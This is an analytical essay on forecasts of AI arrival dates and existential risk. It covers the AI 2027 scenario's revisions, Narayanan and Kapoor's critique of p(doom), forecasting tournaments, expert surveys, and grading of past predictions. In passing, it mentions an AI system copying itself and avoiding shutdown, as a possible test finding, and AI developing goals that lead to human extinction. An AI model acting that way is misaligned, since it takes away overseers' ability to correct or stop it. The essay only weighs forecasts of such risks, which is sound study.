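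The dates may instead depend too heavily on whatever the forecasters last looked at. A bug and an overlooked assumption helped to move one forecast by years, and Kokotajlo cut a target by two-thirds because of a single impressive model. Then METR's assessment of one company moved Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi agrees with the direction of that change but thinks it was overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months, and he asks why forecasters didn't believe it until METR repeated it.

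Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Observations of past progress are noisy, and a small error in estimating how fast exponential growth is accelerating can cause a large error in the predicted date.

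The April and November changes were mostly responses to evidence, even if the November one was too large. The December change mostly corrected errors, and there is no reason to think the group has found them all. Anyone using these forecasts should expect the median to move by two or three years again, in either direction, so a decision should not depend on whether it currently falls in 2027 or 2030.

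The possibility of an early date has held up better than any particular median. Across all five forecasts, Kokotajlo's medians stayed between 2027 and 2029 and Lifland's between 2027 and 2032. Kwa's more cautious model reached 2032 without using the time horizon. These models all assume, like most of titotal's six curves, that progress will not stall, so none of them can estimate the chance that it will.

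## Whether an expert's probability should carry weight

Timeline models end when some capability arrives, so officials mostly have to rely on an expert's estimate for what happens after that. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Hinton also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate this chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

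Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of existential risk from AI are worthless as a basis for public policy. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and people who worry about AI call their own estimate of it "p(doom)". Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind academics or companies making these estimates, but they object when a government uses one to justify burdensome restrictions, because the government should then explain to the public where the number came from.

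Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on this without asking how they got the figure. A forecaster could answer by pointing to past cases, calculating from a theory, or appealing to personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail to justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

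### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The insurer has to choose the class, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a class is harder for political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that its exit would still belong to several classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to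 build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened civilisation, but observers have recorded thousands of small ones. Impacts become rarer with size in a predictable way, so scientists can extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide. Together, these results give a probability that a sceptic can check.

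Even plenty of data would not be enough without the physics. titotal shows this with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers catalogued over 13,000 attacks across fifty years and found that the deaths follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within fifty years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in death toll and the extrapolation crosses seven more, so a slight downward curve in the trend could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

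Forecasters of AI catastrophe have much less to work with. The closest thing to a theory is Cotra's comparison with the brain's computation, which gave a huge range of estimates for when a powerful system might arrive and did not address whether people could control it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on personal judgement still needs past cases or a theory, but doesn't have to explain which ones the probability is based on. They would accept a good track record in place of an explanation, as people do for election forecasts, but they don't think anyone can have a track record at predicting extinction.

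### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other large risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about geopolitics and economics. Over four stages, participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others.

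Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more for being close. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
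| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Estimates varied widely around each median. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and another quarter put it so close to zero that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't tell it from zero on the published graph. They note that a fairly worried expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster therefore still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of trying to persuade each other.

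The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* acknowledges that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

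Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, if anyone, because earlier research found that training in forecasting helps more than knowledge of a subject. The reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, also seem to support lower probabilities. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. But the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another. They form a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so the scores may reflect familiarity more than insight. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, found that the two groups had done equally well overall.

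The experts weren't a neutral sample either. One reader commenting on the institute's announcement quotes the report's finding that 42% of experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another commenter notes that about half the experts dropped out, while fewer than a fifth of the superforecasters did. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his complaint that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions.

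A government agency deciding where to place its next research grant might not need to know which group was right. The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their probabilities of extinction differed eightfold. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on catastrophic risks, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first and AI second. They seem to have thought that AI was getting too little attention even for a modest risk.

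### A 250-fold disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The organisers picked people for their disagreement, so their views differ more than those of experts in general.

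The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still about 170-fold apart. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

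The two sides disagreed almost entirely about what would happen once AI was powerful. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. Dividing each group's final estimate of the risk of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough probability of catastrophe if such AI exists, which is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group.

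Worried and sceptical participants differed over how soon AI would go far beyond people in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic's date was 2450. The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and worried participants with the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did to large mammals on most continents. The worried participants also trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

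The organisers hoped to find questions whose answers by 2030 would narrow the groups' disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The sceptics seemed much more worried about the longer term. They gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, compared with the worried group's 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction.

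Narayanan and Kapoor see such results as a sign that forecasts of extinction mostly reflect the beliefs forecasters already held. This seems right, but evidence can inform some of those beliefs. For example, there is a long historical record of how fast institutions adopt and restrain new technologies, even though there is none for superintelligence.

### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster

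An official could still use track records to decide whom to believe, provided that good forecasters score visibly better than bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they don't when the events are rare. Their argument uses two common scores. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

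| Forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.010 | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |

When a rare event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores almost as well as one who said 0.1%. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, and then says 1%, even if the true probability is one in a million.

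The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. If *ε* is the 1% floor, the exact forecaster's average advantage on those events is *ε*/4 under the logarithmic score and *ε*²/3 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantages are *ε*²/4 and *ε*³/3.

This advantage can be detected only when it is larger than the variation due to luck. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). This equals the advantage when *N* = 0.1 ÷ advantage².

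| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage on events below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| Average advantage over all events | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Forecasts before luck is as small as the advantage | 160 million | 900 billion |

The essay's figures of a "hundred million" and a "trillion" keep only the powers of *ε*, 1/*ε*⁴ and 1/*ε*⁶. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, the full calculation gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion forecasts, which is more than anyone will ever make.

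The figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get an easier set. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, which cancels out most of the luck. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough with either score. Only 1% of those would be about events rare enough to matter, so an organiser who chose only such events would need about 1,000 questions. Detecting a gross overestimate would take even fewer. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and those forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

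Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody could ever detect a systematic overestimate of rare events, since a test with a few hundred suitable questions could do it. They need only the weaker claim that nobody can set such a test for AI extinction, and that claim is sound. There aren't 300 unrelated questions about AI ending civilisation that will each be settled within a few years, and someone who is good at judging volcanic eruptions or coups may be no good at judging superintelligence. Some of the tournament's organisers had accepted much of this before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

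Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also encourages higher forecasts, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of the range. More precisely, according to a note to the essay, the score rewards reporting the average. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. That is 5,000 times the lower figure, but it is also the right number for a decision about a single event, so this part of the apparent inflation isn't an error.

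### Different questions, different answers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks separately when every occupation could be automated. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. The next round, from December 2024, gave 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ by so much. A minister could hear "within twenty years" or "around the end of the century" from the same survey, depending on which result an adviser quoted.

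The survey invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, and used answers from 1,580. It probably missed many people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic problem with averaging opinions. If most respondents share a bias, the average will have it too, however large the sample.

People's estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then gave the same group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Because both the format and the examples changed, we can't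 tell which mattered more. In the comments on the tournament's announcement, an institute employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

titotal describes another way that a percentage can mislead. Asked about the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, a modest person might say 5%, because 99% confidence in anything feels arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the modest answer is 700 times too high. Some of the 5% and 10% answers about AI may come from the same habit, and a survey that reports only the numbers can't show how many.

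The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

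Those dates assume that AGI does arrive this century. Multiplying 80% by one half gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. A reader who remembers only "2050" will think the panel expects AGI several years earlier than it does. The experts also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

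The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel in May and June for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause more than 10% of people to die within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if progress was rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% for the same kind of event without any condition. The panels had different members, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows no visible jump in experts' estimates of the risk despite the rapid progress in between.

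The median answer to the AI Impacts question about human extinction or similarly severe loss of human power rose from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in the 2024 survey. An official could therefore report either that experts' fears had doubled or that they had hardly changed.

Forecasters agree more when the event is nearer and less extreme. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and its superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups put the chance of the event coming by 2031, if it happened, at one in four, which implies about 16% for the experts. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, 272 experts in a separate survey estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030. The two events are defined differently,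 but the estimates differ by a few percentage points rather than by a factor of 100.

### Why a doubtful number can still be useful

A government judges how likely a catastrophe is whenever it decides whether to license AI developers or pause development, even if it never writes the judgement down. If it rejects licensing, for example, it has treated the danger as too small to justify the burden. People can agree that a risk is "remote" or "serious" while meaning very different probabilities.

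Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism, and they offer her remark as evidence that officials misread probabilities. But the misunderstanding came to light only because Khan gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, they might have assumed that she agreed with them.

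Explicit numbers also let people find where they disagree. The study that found a 250-fold gap could trace it to disagreement about what happens after powerful AI arrives only because participants gave separate probabilities for its arrival and its effects. Forecasters can also say in advance how much a particular finding would change their minds, so that an opponent can later hold them to it. The participants did this for a test of whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

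The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that if nobody can justify a 10% estimate of extinction risk, nobody can justify calling the risk negligible either. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader asked how they could know this, given everything else they had written. The same reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and asked for policies that also help if the risk is high.

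They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so they see no need to examine reasons why forecasts might be too low. A government could reasonably adopt that principle, but accepting it provides no evidence about whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%.

Another reader of the essay raises an objection that is harder for defenders to answer, which is that a single p(doom) doesn't show policymakers how much a measure would change the risk. Two experts who agree about how dangerous the technology is may still give 1% and 20%, because only the first expects governments to step in. If a government then cites the 1% as a reason to do nothing, the estimate no longer applies, because it assumed that governments would act. This is a practical problem, since the 2023 study found that expectations about society's response were part of the disagreement. Forecasters can reduce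 it by giving separate figures for different policies, much as the expert panel did for slow and rapid progress.

A p(doom) given without reasoning deserves very little weight, whether it is high or low. A forecast deserves more if it states its conditions and separates the chance that superintelligence arrives from the chance that it causes harm, mainly because readers can identify the part they disagree with. Even then, a single number doesn't show how much of it reflects ignorance, which is why CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends other mathematical tools.

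### Forecasts of arrival

Most of this debate is about extinction, but the forecasts governments hear are often about dates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects. They agree that a forecaster who has predicted earlier milestones well has earned some trust about later ones.

Their strongest objections are much weaker for forecasts of dates. Forecasters can extrapolate from records of computing power, research spending and test scores, and many milestone forecasts can be checked within months. Forecasters also don't usually consider the arrival of AGI by a given year a rare event. Suppose one forecaster keeps giving 50% to events whose true chance is 20%, and a rival gives 20%. After only 22 such questions, the rival has about a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score.

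Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how milestones are defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought exam results meant little for policy. They said they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority if they believed such a forecast about real parity.

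The expert panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation and limits cost, so passing exams would not be enough to meet it. The median expert's answers imply about a 40% chance that it will be met by 2050. That is well short of 96%, and the question depends on what a majority of panel members will say. But Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this kind of forecast could matter, which is a large concession. To reject it as a guide to policy, they would have to argue that 40% is too low to act on, or that the panel is wrong.

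Forecasting superintelligence requires extrapolating further from the data than forecasting AGI does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, in discussing reference classes, that how well the past guides a forecast is a matter of degree. Someone who has correctly predicted scores on coding tests has shown skill that probably carries over to predicting next year's scores. That skill carries over less well to predicting when AI will be able to run a research programme, and even less well to predicting the date of superintelligence.

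A government that dismisses every published probability of extinction may still have to plan for powerful AI. In the 2023 study, people who put the risk of catastrophe at about one in a thousand were as sure as the worried group that such AI would arrive this century.

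## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Even Narayanan and Kapoor would give weight to a forecaster's good record on AI milestones. Enough forecasts have now reached their target dates to show who has such a record, as long as enthusiasts and sceptics are scored by the same standard.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This forecast is easy to grade because it made a specific claim with a date, and the rules of chess settle who won. A simple baseline that takes no insight is to predict each year that the best people will still be ahead the next year. That baseline was right every year until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and that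 forecast failed too.

Simon expected too much too soon. A fair assessment also has to count people who expected too little, and has to score all of a forecaster's predictions, including the forgotten ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes such a list. It made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and, by its own count, had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent for predictions of unlikely events and poor for near-certain ones, so it means little without a baseline.

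### The tournament's first answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament follows these rules unusually well because its participants wrote down probabilities in 2022 for questions with agreed tests for settling them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI ability, both groups had considered the actual result unlikely.

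| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave this set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results probably share a cause, since language models improved faster than most participants expected. If the results were independent, the ratio would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. Counting all four as one surprise reduces it to about 3.

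Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In all these examples the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical.

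Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. On the AI questions, though, a forecast of no change would have done very badly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend line. An official without access to a forecasting panel could therefore reasonably start from a trend.

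The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Neither side can use these results to claim that better forecasters agree with it. However, the comparison uses accuracy across subjects, including carbon capture, so it can't rule out that people who foresaw AI's progress in particular hold different views about its dangers.

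### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for the years that had already passed.

| Year of the story | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
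| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of the predictions in Kokotajlo's story were right and a fifth were wrong, with most of the errors in the last year. The grader rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, as a rough substitute for a baseline, and every outright miss was rated at least 3. This record is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo presented as one plausible path.

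The grades are rough, though. The grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, and the story had no rules for judging whether its claims came true. One of the hits the grader found most impressive was the prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, described this prediction to Kokotajlo as a miss because some developers did train bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo didn't object.

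In that interview Kokotajlo also reviews his forecasts for the later years. He had foreseen that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering, and that agents would follow. He also named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant. He had expected developers to create agents by training language models on games, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. New chip factories came much more slowly than he predicted. He had also expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate liberal and conservative systems, and he says he basically got this wrong. Some of his forecasts were too cautious. His story had hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

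Collier repeats a remark that wild futurists have a better record on AI than sensible moderates. Kokotajlo agrees and says the people who were too optimistic are a small minority. But nobody listed the futurists in advance, and people are more likely to reread an old blog post if it turned out to be right. A full list would include Simon, Good and Yudkowsky, whose early dates have passed, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who according to Kokotajlo had expected AGI by now.

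### The pace of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company month by month until AI automates its research and becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo's group, which wrote the scenario, graded its first months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. For each numerical prediction, the group compared the actual change with the change predicted by that date. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group estimated that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

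The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The result also depends on which forecast the group grades. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace that the group's 2025 model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it had shared, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer measure because readers saw the graph.

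In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%. This isn't directly comparable with the February figure, because the group had dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. That makes sense for measuring current speed, but a track record should include old misses. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The group wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure, since AI did seem more prominent than a year earlier.

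In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had expected for five months later. In February, AI's contribution to research had been among the quantities running behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. The acceleration in November also exceeded nearly all the forecasts from the group's newer model, so within a year the group's forecasts had been both too high and too low.

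The apparent success rate of a set of forecasts depends heavily on which predictions are counted. By April 2026 the *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count, had listed 53 predictions, of which 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track and 4 behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Of the 31 predictions with a verdict, 27 (87%) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, while the 14 confirmed predictions made up only 26% of the whole list. Both figures match the tracker, but "on track" is a judgement about an unfinished event, so only the confirmed predictions should count as hits.

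Kokotajlo's group uses this pace to make new forecasts. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If growth in computing power and staff slows, as the group expects, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both forecasts assume that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. So far, the scenario has been checked only on its opening, in which agents improve and companies spend more, and not on the intelligence explosion, which it sets in 2027.

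### O'Shaughnessy's doubts after three years

In September 2023, O'Shaughnessy raised doubts about scaling, data and costs, but attached no dates to them and worded most as possibilities, which no outcome could prove wrong. To grade these doubts, someone has to turn them into a testable claim, such as that a shortage of computing power, data or money will have slowed AI progress by late 2026. That is somewhat unfair to an author who was listing uncertainties, but without it sceptics could never be marked wrong.

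The claim proved wrong, since METR's time horizons and its assessment of Anthropic both showed progress speeding up. People who extended the 2023 trend made better forecasts than those who expected it to break.

O'Shaughnessy was partly right to expect that developers would need technical breakthroughs. Kokotajlo's group estimated in early 2026, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Some sceptics inferred that AI would stall once training runs stopped growing. Training runs may have stopped growing for a while, but models kept improving, partly because developers trained them to reason at length and to act as agents.

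Developers did look beyond existing text for training data, and the problem sets that Kokotajlo describes are one new source. METR tentatively thought that a shortage of data would not stop Anthropic's progress in the coming year. A 2023 forecast that funding would run short within three years would also have been wrong. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October 2025, and the AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. Revenue isn't profit, though, so investors could still decide that the costs are too high.

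The doubt about reliability has held up best. O'Shaughnessy predicted that current methods would make systems gradually more reliable, and they have. He also predicted that provably reliable systems would need fundamental breakthroughs, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose model with proven reliability. GPT-5's consistent failures on some of METR's tasks and the poor judgement of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested both fit this doubt, though stronger models have come out since. The improvement in models over time also supports the forecasters who expected progress.

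The superforecasters in the tournament took a greater risk of being proved wrong than O'Shaughnessy did. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and that forecast scored badly. When sceptics publish a number like that, others can learn from the outcome.

### How surveyed dates have moved

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times. The table gives the date by which the researchers' combined forecast puts a 50% chance on AI that can do every task, not the later date for automating every occupation.

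| Survey | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In these surveys, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, almost entirely after 2022. If human-level AI were always the same number of years away, as people sometimes joke, the date would have moved eight years later. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that forecasters on Metaculus also moved their median date for the first general AI system earlier, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

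*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which let respondents pick any year from 2012 onwards. The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. The survey used a less demanding definition than later ones, AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and asked different groups of people. Still, someone who followed only the headlines would have seen the date go from 2040 to 2061 and then back to 2042.

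A run of changes in one direction can mean that forecasters react too slowly. Anyone who knows that next year's answer will be earlier should give the earlier answer now, so a good forecaster's revisions ought to be hard to predict. But three changes are a short run, and if each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way a quarter of the time. The changes show that researchers saw more progress than they had expected. In a year without news, the median should drift later, because the earliest dates have passed without anything happening.

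Extrapolating the shift in the forecast date would be a mistake. The date moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. If it kept moving at that rate, it would match the actual date around the end of 2026, which is earlier than even Kokotajlo's group expects AI to outperform top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats the change in forecasts as stronger evidence because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all moved in the same direction. Their agreement adds some evidence, but less than if the three were independent, because the people behind them were all watching the same chatbots improve. The report also notes that rewording a question can move the forecast date by ten to fifteen years even when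 the definition stays the same, which is about as large as the whole change from 2022 to 2023. Comparing answers to the same question over time is therefore safer than relying on any one date.

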